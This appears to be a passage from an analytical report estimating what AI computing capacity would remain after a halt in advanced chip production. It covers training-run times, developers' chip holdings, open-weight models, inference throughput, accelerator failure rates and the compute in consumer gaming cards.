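seconds = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

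An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. Developers have trained most large models mainly at 16 bits because lower precision can make training unstable. At 40% utilisation, each H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A well-run cluster can reach 40% utilisation. Meta reported 38 to 43% when it trained Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 H100s in 2024.

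OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, by outside estimates. It came out in March 2023 and led Epoch AI's index of language model capability for roughly a year. The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released the model in July 2025.

Developers have probably done larger runs since then without publishing the details. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would take around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4.

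The table shows how long each run would take on the stock at the end of 2025, on the 49 million H100e projected for the end of 2026, and on one percent of each.

| Training run | FLOP | 20 million H100e | 1% (200,000) | 49 million H100e | 1% (490,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 42 minutes | 3 days | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 18 hours | 73 days | 7 hours | 30 days |
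| Largest run in late 2026 (extrapolated) | 5 × 10²⁷ | 7 days | 2 years | 3 days | 10 months |

A much smaller cluster of 10,000 H100e could repeat the GPT-4 training run in 58 days. A Grok 4 run on the same cluster would take four years, by which time many of the chips might have failed.

The H100e count slightly understates what some older chips can do in training. For chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI compares their 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed (*AI Chip Users*, 2026). In 16-bit training, these chips do twice as much work as their H100e figures imply.

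### Why one run can't use the whole stock

The chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, so developers normally keep them close together. The largest known site has about 1.1 million H100e. If used for nothing else, it could complete a Grok 4-size run in 13 days and one ten times larger in about four and a half months. A bigger run would need several sites, and the links between them could slow it down.

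Mixing different chips causes further losses, because the faster ones must wait for the slower ones at every step. If an operator gave H100s and A100s equal shares of the work, the H100s would sit idle about two thirds of the time. Giving the A100s less work would help, but the operator would also have to fit the model into chips with different amounts of memory. Google's and Amazon's accelerators, which together make up about 8 million of the 20 million chips sold by late 2025, need different software from Nvidia's.

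These obstacles limit the size of a single run much more than the number of separate runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that a developer with 1 million H100e could do dozens of GPT-4-size runs at once. If it did 30, each would have about 33,000 H100e and take 17 or 18 days. Each run could use one type of chip in one building.

### Experiments and users take most of the capacity

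Developers train many smaller models before a large one, to test changes in the data, model design and training method. They also use existing models to write synthetic training data. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

Reinforcement learning takes longer than the table above suggests for the same number of operations. Memory speed limits how fast the model can generate its attempts, so utilisation can fall well below 40%.

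In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and development, which includes training, and about half to serve users, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, research and development took a larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. If experiments took a similar share of research and development in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's total computing power.

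Epoch AI estimated how much computing power the five largest American developers were using in December 2025. The last column shows how long each would need to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's using a quarter of its chips.

| Developer | H100e (millions) | 90% interval | Days for a Grok 4-size run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 34 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 37 |
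| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 49 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 59 |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 95 |

All five could therefore have matched the largest known run in about three months or less while still running experiments and serving users. Their combined 6.1 million H100e was less than a third of the chips sold by then. OpenAI had 17 times the computing power it had at the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4.

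After a production halt, a developer could change this split. If OpenAI stopped serving users, it could double its research and development, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its rented chips. A government that took over a developer's chips wouldn't depend on that revenue. A developer repeating a known recipe could reasonably cut experiments, but one trying to build a better model would have less reason to, since better methods would be the main source of progress once the hardware stopped improving.

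In a year at 40% utilisation, 49 million H100e would perform about 6 × 10²⁹ operations. If final training runs used a tenth of that, developers could do about 120 runs of Grok 4's size, or 12 runs ten times larger.

### Good models from small and old clusters

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. Training took 2.79 million chip-hours in total, according to DeepSeek's technical report, and the main part took less than two months. On many tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models. The cluster had 0.01% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025.

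V3 needed so little computing partly because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. Each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) sets out. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, which gives a rule of thumb for training:

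training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. Given the chip-hours used in the main training, the chips ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, so the chips reached only about 17% of that peak. Switching to 8 bits therefore doesn't automatically halve the training time.

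DeepSeek notes that the 2.79 million chip-hours don't include its earlier research and experiments. An inexperienced team with 2,048 chips would probably have needed far more than two months.

Developers could train a model like GPT-4 on older chips. OpenAI has never disclosed the hardware it used for GPT-4, but the chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that the company had trained it on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Nvidia sold about a million A100s and A800s from 2022 onwards, enough for 40 clusters of that size, although these chips provide only about 2% of the computing power of all existing accelerators.

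### Starting from an open-weight model

After a halt, everyone could still build on existing models. Companies would have their own, and anyone else could use open-weight models, whose parameters are already on computers all over the world.

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that the gap had been about four months since January. It may be wider in some fields. In October, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A halt at the end of 2026 would therefore leave the public with models roughly as good as the best closed models of mid-2026.

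These models are too large for any single accelerator. The next table shows how many chips are needed just to hold their weights at 4 bits per parameter. The model sizes come from SemiAnalysis (GLM-5.3), NVIDIA (DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3) and Epoch AI (Kimi K2.6). The Chinese developer Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Weights (gigabytes) | H100s | H200s | GB300s |
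|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 744 | 372 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,000 | 500 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | 800 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 1,400 | 18 | 10 | 5 |

Running a model takes extra memory for each user's conversation, and H100s usually come in servers of eight. In practice, one server could run GLM-5.3 or Kimi K2.6, two could run DeepSeek V4 Pro, and three could run Kimi K3. At 2024 prices, the eight chips in a server cost $200,000 to $256,000, which a small company or a university department could afford. The 4.4 million Hopper chips sold by October 2025 could hold about 550,000 copies of Kimi K2.6, and each copy could serve many people.

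People could also train these models further. The least demanding methods keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones, which takes little more hardware than running the model. Adjusting every weight takes much more memory, because the chips must also store the adjustments and running averages of past ones. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters would require 16,000 gigabytes, or at least 200 H100s.

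Continuing to train an existing model would require a manageable amount of computation. Kimi K2.6, for example, has about 32 billion active parameters, so training it on another trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand H100s could do that in just under six days at 40% utilisation.

DeepSeek has shown how much additional training can improve an existing model. It built R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, by applying reinforcement learning to V3. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek reported using 512 H800s and about 147,000 chip-hours, 5% of what V3 had taken. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, in mathematics and programming. Developers now put far more computing into reinforcement learning than they did in January 2025, when R1 was released, so a similar improvement over today's open-weight models would probably take more computing.

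### Older chips struggle with the largest models

A chip can have enough memory to hold a model and still run it poorly. An AI agent working on a large programming task may need to keep more than 100,000 tokens of instructions, code and earlier steps in context. The chips store intermediate results for all of these tokens in the KV cache, which they read again for every new token.

The memory needed for long requests is a problem for older hardware, as Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 show. The cache takes up about 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token request and grows in proportion to length, reaching about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. The weights fill 500, and the remaining 140 can hold about 31 sessions of 128,000 tokens, or four per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes and could hold about 4,500 such sessions, or 62 per chip.

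*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which was used to measure the 4.6-fold growth in agentic inference capacity. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on agentic tasks, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. The links between chips alone make a large difference. On the index, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, even though both use the same generation of silicon.

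Measurements on real hardware also show gaps far larger than 2.5-fold. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark of how many agents each chip can support at once. Nvidia's GB300 supported 57.5, while its H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, supported 1.4. SemiAnalysis found that chips in a rack of GB200s, the GB300's predecessor, performed up to 55 times as well as H100s.

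The advantage of newer chips seems to grow with model size. According to Nvidia, a GB300 rack produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as H200 servers when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much when running Kimi K3. Part of the difference is probably that, at 4 bits, DeepSeek V4 Pro fits into one eight-chip H200 server, while Kimi K3 has to be split across several, and the links between servers are slower than those within one. Nvidia has an interest in making its newest product look good, and "up to" figures describe the most favourable settings, so typical gaps will be smaller.

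The A100's relatively high memory bandwidth helps most with a model small enough to fit on one or a few chips. For a trillion-parameter model doing long tasks, the amount of memory and the speed of the links between chips matter more.

If all 4.4 million Hoppers in the remaining stock were H100s, they would equal about 1.8 million GB300s in arithmetic but only about 176,000 in agentic inference. Some are H200s, which would raise the inference figure somewhat. Nvidia had sold 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025. After a halt, operators would do best to run large agents on the newest racks and use older chips for training and for smaller models.

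### How much text the newest chips could produce

Epoch AI has estimated how fast the 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could generate text if all of them ran Kimi K2.6. These chips had about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate compares the time a rack needs for arithmetic with the time it needs to move data from memory, and the longer of the two determines the speed.

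Suppose each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. To serve *B* users together, a GB200 rack needs about 1.5 × *B* milliseconds to do the arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds to move the data. The 869 milliseconds is the time needed to read the weights once for each of the 1,000 output tokens, and it is the same for any number of users. Adding users therefore raises total output per second until *B* reaches about 870, when arithmetic becomes the limit. With 25,000 tokens of input, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 users.

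Real systems run slower than these ideal speeds. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs and found that chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. After correcting for this, it estimated a worldwide capacity of 20 billion output tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for 25,000 and 500 million for 128,000. Even the lowest figure is about 150,000 tokens a month for every person on Earth.

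AI providers were processing a total of around 5 billion tokens a second, including input. Epoch AI concludes that the Blackwell chips could have handled all of them with Kimi K2.6 if the requests were short or of medium length. Agents are more demanding. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what the chips could produce on the longest tasks.

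Token use has been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size has grown about 3.4-fold. A halt would stop most of the growth in capacity but not the growth in demand, so access to large models would become more expensive or providers would have to ration it.

Operators could still get more output from the same chips by serving more users at once, each more slowly. In a November 2026 benchmark that Nexithon Technologies describes, a system built on Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips produced 804 tokens a second for five simultaneous requests, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, each user received only 32 tokens a second and often waited several seconds for the first token, but total output was 61 times as high.

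Ordinary storage can also help chips produce more. The companies WEKA and Nebius ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on one server with eight B300s, handling 512 coding sessions at a time. When the server kept earlier context on flash drives, it produced 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour as when it relied on high-bandwidth memory alone. Without the drives, 60% of the work of reading prompts was spent on text the system had already processed earlier in the session.

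## How long would the chips last without replacements?

Most accelerators would probably still work ten years after a production halt. The best records suggest that 1 to 4% of well-maintained chips fail each year, which would leave between two thirds and nine tenths working after a decade. The main danger is a hidden defect in a widely used chip model. One such defect in the Titan supercomputer raised yearly losses from well under 1% to more than 20%.

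A decade is longer than the usual estimates. Epoch AI, for example, assumes that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. But owners stop using chips because a better one is on sale, because the old one is fully depreciated, or because it has broken. After a halt nobody could buy anything better, so only breakage would shrink the stock.

### Outclassed or written off, but still working

To measure how quickly chips become outclassed, Epoch AI calculated the time from each design's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Frontier models were those among the ten largest by training computation when they came out. For five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years.

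How long developers used a chip in the past reflects how quickly it became obsolete. They moved to newer chips because those did more work for the same money and electricity, though Epoch AI notes that the older ones stayed in wide use. When Epoch counted all notable models and not only the largest, at least one chip design was still in use 6.5 years after its release. After a halt, no better chips would come out, so owners would not have that reason to retire the best ones they had.

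Accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years its owner expects to use it. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big AI companies of inflating their profits by assuming that the hardware would last five or six years, when new generations arrive every two or three. Nvidia replied that its customers' assumptions matched real use, and that A100s from 2020 were still heavily used. That year Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, while Meta raised its own to five and a half. The dispute was about how long old chips can earn money in competition with new ones, and a halt in advanced chip production would remove that competition.

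Even very old chips can earn enough to cover their electricity costs. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a 128-chip cluster entirely from second-hand parts. Its V100s had cost $10,000 each when new and sold for about $60 by March 2026. The cluster ran a 70-billion-parameter model at about 1,500 tokens a second, one twenty-fifth the rate of a server with eight B200s. Electricity cost between 7 and 28 cents per million tokens, depending on the country, while a commercial provider charged 88 cents for a model of that size.

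The V100s used roughly 40 times as much electricity per token as the B200s, so an owner short of power would normally scrap them. After a halt, the V100s would be worth keeping wherever power was available. Each newer chip that failed would also free up electricity for older ones.

### Most failures don't kill a chip

Breakage is harder to measure because operators mostly record interruptions, many of which don't permanently disable a chip. Chips in a training run work in step, so a fault in one usually stops the whole job until it restarts from the last saved copy of the model. The faulty chip often works again after a restart or reset. In other cases, a technician has to reseat a card or change a cable.

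*Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, reports that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance. In a separate study of 256 chips, restarting the training software fixed 73% of failures.

Meta published an unusually detailed record of interruptions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days, its training run on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta attributed 148 of these stops to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' high-bandwidth memory. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing 9% of its chips a year:

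220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.09

The real loss was almost certainly lower, since one chip can cause several interruptions and many faults clear after a reset.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips, where the rate was also lower. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If each server had eight chips, the same calculation gives about 3% a year for faulty chips and memory. Meta had fixed some specific causes of failure and was quicker to remove malfunctioning chips. Because a removed chip can't cause another interruption, the 3% slightly understates the failure rate.

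A few bad machines can cause a large share of the errors. In that job, seven servers caused all 37 interruptions from numerical errors. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case in Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois. Four of its 848 A100s and A40s (a cheaper related chip) produced more than 60% of the 63,253 errors logged over 855 days.

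Despite these errors, Delta's servers were available 99.5% of the time. At most 14 chips, or 0.7% a year, had the most serious kinds of memory fault. The operators probably replaced those chips, but the study doesn't give the number of others that failed for different reasons.

Cao and colleagues ran a cluster of 128 V100s continuously for a year and had to replace only one, a loss of 0.8%. The cluster had 58 incidents, 50 of which were fixed by resets. Because the loss rate is based on a single failure, the true rate could easily be as high as 4%. The team had also tested the chips under heavy load beforehand and rejected the weak ones. However, the chips had already been used in commercial data centres, which usually retire them after about three years.

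Some operators report much higher failure rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If every failure hit a different machine, 24 to 60% of the machines would fail each year. Repaired machines go back into service, but a repair today may mean fitting a new card. After a halt, technicians would have to use a second-hand card or repair the old one.

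### Memory faults

High-bandwidth memory was the largest single cause of interruptions in Meta's later job, at 23%. A bit in memory sometimes flips from 0 to 1 or the reverse. The chip corrects a single flipped bit, but two flips in the same piece of data can stop the program. Nvidia's A100 and later chips can then replace the faulty row of cells with a spare.

An A100 can replace up to 512 faulty memory rows with spares. But each section of memory has its own limited supply, so a chip whose faults keep occurring in one place can run out of spares there before reaching that limit. On Delta, the spare rows and other safeguards kept chips working after 71% of double-bit errors.

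Newer chips have more memory that can go wrong. One study cited in *Leto* found that H100s with 96 gigabytes of memory had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as A100s with 40 gigabytes. The H100s' memory is 2.4 times as large, which would explain most of the difference.

### Heat and ageing in the Titan supercomputer

The largest long-term failure record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It had 18,688 Nvidia K20X cards, each carrying one chip, and ran from 2012 to 2019. Its operators describe the cards' failures in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018).

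At first, about one of Titan's cards failed each week, or 0.3% of the cards a year. Failures began to rise in July 2015 and peaked at 12 cards a day, equivalent to 23% a year. The chips were sound, but another part of the card had a manufacturing fault. Technicians couldn't easily repair that part, so they had to replace whole cards.

By then Nvidia had stopped making the K20X, which put Titan's operators in much the same position as chip owners after a halt. Nvidia and the operators eventually found or made only enough cards to replace 9,500, about half the total. The replacements then failed at about one a day, or 4% a year, while the 9,188 older cards failed at about five a day, or 20% a year.

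Heat was the main contributor. Cards near the top of a cabinet failed sooner and more often than those lower down. At the peak, Nvidia's model, based on each card's age, position and exposure to heat, predicted with over 90% accuracy which cards would fail. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) later analysed more than 100,000 years of combined card lifetimes and also found that survival depended on how well the cooling system removed heat. *SSH-Net* (2026) analysed the same data and again found lower survival at the top of the cabinets.

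*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) examined 19,319 GPU cards installed in the Titan supercomputer before 2016. Of these, 3,093 failed with memory errors and 1,127 lost their connection to the rest of the computer, a total of 22%. More would have failed if the operators hadn't removed thousands of cards as a precaution. Many of the failures came when the cards were around 3.5 years old, so a projection from Titan's first two years would have been badly wrong.

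### How fast the stock would shrink

If a constant share of the chips, *r*, dies each year, the number left after *t* years is:

chips left = chips at the start × (1 − *r*)^*t*

The table applies this to the 49 million H100 equivalents (H100e) projected for the end of 2026. It excludes any weaker chips that older factories might add.

| Yearly loss | Time until half are left | H100e left after 5 years (millions) | After 10 years | After 20 years |
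|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 42 | 36 | 27 |
| 9% | 7 years | 31 | 19 | 7 |
| 20% | 3 years | 16 | 5 | 0.6 |

A loss of about 3% a year fits the evidence best for chips in good conditions. It matches the rate in Meta's later job, and is slightly below the rate for Titan's replacement cards and above the rate for the second-hand V100s. The 9% figure is a cautious upper estimate because it counts every chip and memory fault in the Llama 3 run as a permanent failure. A loss of 20% a year has occurred only in one defective chip model.

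Even if 20% of the surviving chips failed each year, the chips would perform about as much computation over their remaining lives as the full stock could in four and a half years without failures. At a 3% failure rate, they would perform 33 years' worth.

Real losses would not be constant, however, because new hardware often fails early. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on the training of a family of language models, notes that a brand-new cluster is more likely to contain faulty chips. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that dealing with recurring problems cut the daily rate of hardware failures from 2% to 0.1%. If sales keep growing at their recent pace, chips less than a year old would make up about 60% of the computing power at the time of a halt. Losses might therefore be high in the first few months, when owners would normally send faulty chips back for replacement.

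Because the stock would be young, many chips would also reach old age at the same time. Suppose one model provided 40% of the computing power and had a defect like Titan's, so that after three years its losses jumped from 3% to 20% a year. If all other chips kept failing at 3% a year, about half the stock would be left after ten years, or 25 million H100e, which is still more than the world had at the end of 2025. No single defect is likely to affect every chip, because the stock includes many designs from several companies.

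Lighter use may lengthen a chip's life. Delta's H100s went thousands of hours between errors, compared with 67 hours for its older servers. Cui and colleagues think this is probably because people used the H100s much less. But the H100s had only recently been installed, so this is weak evidence about how they will age. Even the V100 is less than a decade old, so it is also hard to predict how any current accelerator will perform after ten years of heavy use.

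### Keeping the machines running

Operators can reduce heat by running chips more slowly. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. If an operator could lower both by 10%, switching power would fall by 27% and arithmetic speed by only 10%. For memory-bound work such as generating text, output could fall by even less. Titan's record suggests that cooler chips would last longer, but it doesn't show how many years a given reduction in power would add.

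Steady temperatures should help too, because repeated heating and cooling can loosen the contact between a card and the rest of the server. Cui and colleagues list this as a cause of cards losing their connection.

Taking parts from broken machines would matter even more. A job that needs all eight H100s in a server can't run normally if one has failed. At a loss of 9% a year, 62% of the chips would still work after five years, but only 2% of the servers would have all eight working if nobody moved chips between them. At 3%, the shares would be 86% and 30%. Technicians could recover most of this lost capacity by combining working chips from broken servers into full sets of eight. Swapping chips may be harder with Nvidia's GB200, which has two accelerators and an ordinary processor on one board.

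Spare machines keep a job going while technicians work on the broken ones. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 60 servers, with four more in reserve, that had hardware trouble almost every week. Cao and colleagues kept 10% extra chips. If production stopped, owners would have to set aside spares from the chips they already had, which would at first reduce how much computing they could do.

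Accelerators also depend on many other parts that wear out. Of the eight parts that Cao and colleagues replaced, five were ordinary processors and two were network cards. The cluster had only 32 ordinary processors, so it lost 16% of them in a year. Intel made that model with a 14-nanometre process, which a halt would not affect. Factories could also keep making power supplies, fans and pumps, which don't need leading-edge chips.

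Fast network equipment would be harder to replace. Many links between servers use optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light, and the newest transceivers and switches contain leading-edge chips. *MCCL* (2026) gives an example with 100,000 accelerators, each with its own network link. If a link lasted five years on average, one of the 100,000 would fail about every 26 minutes. Real links can be much more reliable. With the same failure rate per link, Meta's Llama 3 run would have had about 480 link failures in 54 days, but switches and cables interrupted it only 35 times. As accelerators failed, their network equipment would also become available as spares.

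Storage drives caused 30 interruptions in Meta's later job, partly because a bug in their built-in software stopped some of them from saving new data. Owners would therefore need manufacturers to keep fixing software for old hardware, or need to learn to fix it themselves.

Ageing would affect the largest training runs first. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart, which leaves 44% of the time for useful work. If ageing doubled the failure rate, the run would fail again before it finished restarting. Their method restarts only the affected group of chips while the others continue, which cuts the delay to about 3 minutes and raises useful time to 80%. With twice as many failures, about two thirds of the time would still be useful.

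Operators can also reserve their most reliable chips for the biggest jobs. On Titan, a job using 4,000 of the older cards could expect a failure every 11 hours, compared with every 57 hours on the newer ones. In 2017, the operators changed the scheduling system to give large jobs more of the newer cards and send small jobs to the older ones. After a halt, data centres could do the same by training on their most reliable chips and running finished models on the rest, where a failure interrupts only the requests on that machine.

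## How much could gaming cards and other consumer hardware add?

The world's gaming cards have a combined speed of roughly 8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a plausible range of 3 to 15 million. The 8 million figure is about a sixth of the 49 million H100e projected for AI accelerators at the end of 2026. Far less would be available for any shared project, because the cards belong to well over a hundred million owners. When volunteers lent their computers to medical research in 2020, they contributed about 0.2% of cards. Ethereum mining, which paid well, used somewhat under 10%.

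A gaming card is a plug-in board whose chip draws the images in video games. Graphics and AI both require many identical calculations at once, and since 2018 Nvidia's RTX cards have also included units designed for the arithmetic in AI models.

### Counting the cards

Quarterly estimates from the market research firm Jon Peddie Research add up to 26.3 million desktop graphics cards shipped in the first three quarters of 2024, or about 35 million for a full year at that rate (TechPowerUp, 2024; GFreeman, 2024, in *JPR*). Shipments rose to about 44 million in 2025, based on first-half figures from I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* (2025) and second-half figures from GfxSpeak's *JPR* (2025) and *JPR releases Q4’25 AIB report*.

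Manufacturers shipped another 11.8 million cards in the first quarter of 2026 (Peddie, 2026, *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*) and 12.5 million in the second (Peddie, 2026, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*).

| Year | Desktop cards shipped (millions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 48 | Two quarters, doubled |
| 2022 | 35 | Assumed equal to 2024 |
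| 2023 | 35 | Assumed equal to 2024 |
| 2024 | 35 | Three quarters, scaled up |
| 2025 | 44 | Four quarters |
| 2026 | 49 | First half, doubled |

If people use each card for four years, about 160 million cards will be in use at the end of 2026. A five-year life gives 200 million, and a six-year life almost 250 million. Jon Peddie Research also forecasts the number of cards in use, but its forecasts have changed a lot. In late 2024 it expected 119 million by the end of 2028, and in 2026 it expected 193 million by 2030.

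Nvidia gives a lower figure of 100 million Windows computers with RTX cards, including laptops, as of September 2023 (TechPowerUp, 2023). The number has probably grown since then, because it is unlikely that every card sold after that date replaced an older RTX card.

The average speed of a card depends on which models people own. Steam, a PC game store, surveyed its users' hardware in September 2026 and found desktop RTX cards in about 49% of the computers surveyed and RTX laptop chips in another 14% (Steam, 2026). Weighting each desktop model's rated 16-bit speed by its share gives an average of about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Speeds range from about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for an RTX 3050 to 2.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for an RTX 5090.

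The survey's results can jump when the mix of countries changes. The share of users with Steam set to Simplified Chinese rose by 7.4 percentage points that September, and the RTX 5070's share rose from 3.6% to 5.9%. The older RTX 3060 overtook it in October. *GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal* (Lilly, 2026) attributes this to another regional shift. By November the RTX 5070 led again with 3.68%, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). Using that share instead of September's changes the average speed by less than 1%. A bigger problem is that Steam users probably own better cards than other people do.

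Dividing the cards' total speed by the H100's 16-bit speed converts them into H100e:

H100e = number of cards × average FLOP/s ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴)

A hundred million cards averaging 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s would equal about 5 million H100s. The next table varies both the number of cards and their average speed. Its high case counts five years of desktop cards, plus laptops in the proportion Steam found.

| Case | Cards (millions) | Average 16-bit FLOP/s | H100e (millions) |
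|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 3 × 10¹³ | 3 |
| Middle | 160 | 5 × 10¹³ | 8 |
| High | 250 | 6 × 10¹³ | 15 |

These speeds are for the mode that training normally uses, in which the chip multiplies 16-bit numbers but keeps running totals at 32 bits. Nvidia limits its gaming cards to half speed in this mode, but not its data-centre chips. Counting the gaming cards at full speed would double all three results but overstate the cards' value for training.

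### A gaming card beside an H100

Nvidia's specifications show how the best gaming card, the RTX 5090, and the most common one, the RTX 5070, compare with an H100.

| | RTX 5070 | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 62 | 210 | 989 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 12 | 32 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | 672 | 1,792 | 3,350 |
| Link to other chips (gigabytes a second) | 128 | 128 | 900 |
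| Maximum power (watts) | 250 | 575 | 700 |
| Watts per H100e | 4,000 | 2,700 | 700 |

NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations a second. That figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and assumes that the chip can skip half of the operations, so it isn't evidence that the card is faster than an H100.

The RTX 5090 comes closest to the H100 in memory bandwidth, which determines how fast a chip generates text for one user. A 30-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so an RTX 5090 could produce up to 110 tokens a second. An RTX 5070 could run a 14-billion-parameter model at almost 90. A gaming card is therefore sufficient for one person using a small or mid-size model.

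A gaming card slows sharply when a model doesn't fit in its memory. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 38 gigabytes, slightly more than an RTX 5090 has. If the card held 30 gigabytes and fetched the other 8 from the computer's ordinary memory for every token, it would produce about 7 tokens a second, compared with 47 if the whole model fit on the card.

Few gaming cards have even 24 gigabytes of memory. Steam put the share of computers with exactly that much graphics memory at 5.5% in September but only 2.3% in November, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, questions the November memory figures, but the list of card models supports the lower number. The four main models with 24 gigabytes or more have a combined share of 1.8%, which would be about 3 million out of 160 million cards.

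Memory size is also the main obstacle to fine-tuning, or training an existing model further. Adjusting every weight takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so an RTX 5090 can do this only for models with up to 2 billion parameters.

The speed at which chips can exchange data matters most for training a large model. Gaming cards have to exchange data through the computer's general-purpose slots, which carry a seventh as much as the H100's dedicated links. Connections between homes are thousands of times slower still, so ordinary training methods would leave the cards idle nearly all the time.

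Power would also limit their use. At about 200 watts each, 160 million cards would draw 32 gigawatts, slightly more than the accelerators that provide six times as much computing power. Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, gave a similar estimate of up to 30 gigawatts for the PCs and consoles of *Fortnite* players, according to Wccftech's *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers*, but those machines are never all on at once.

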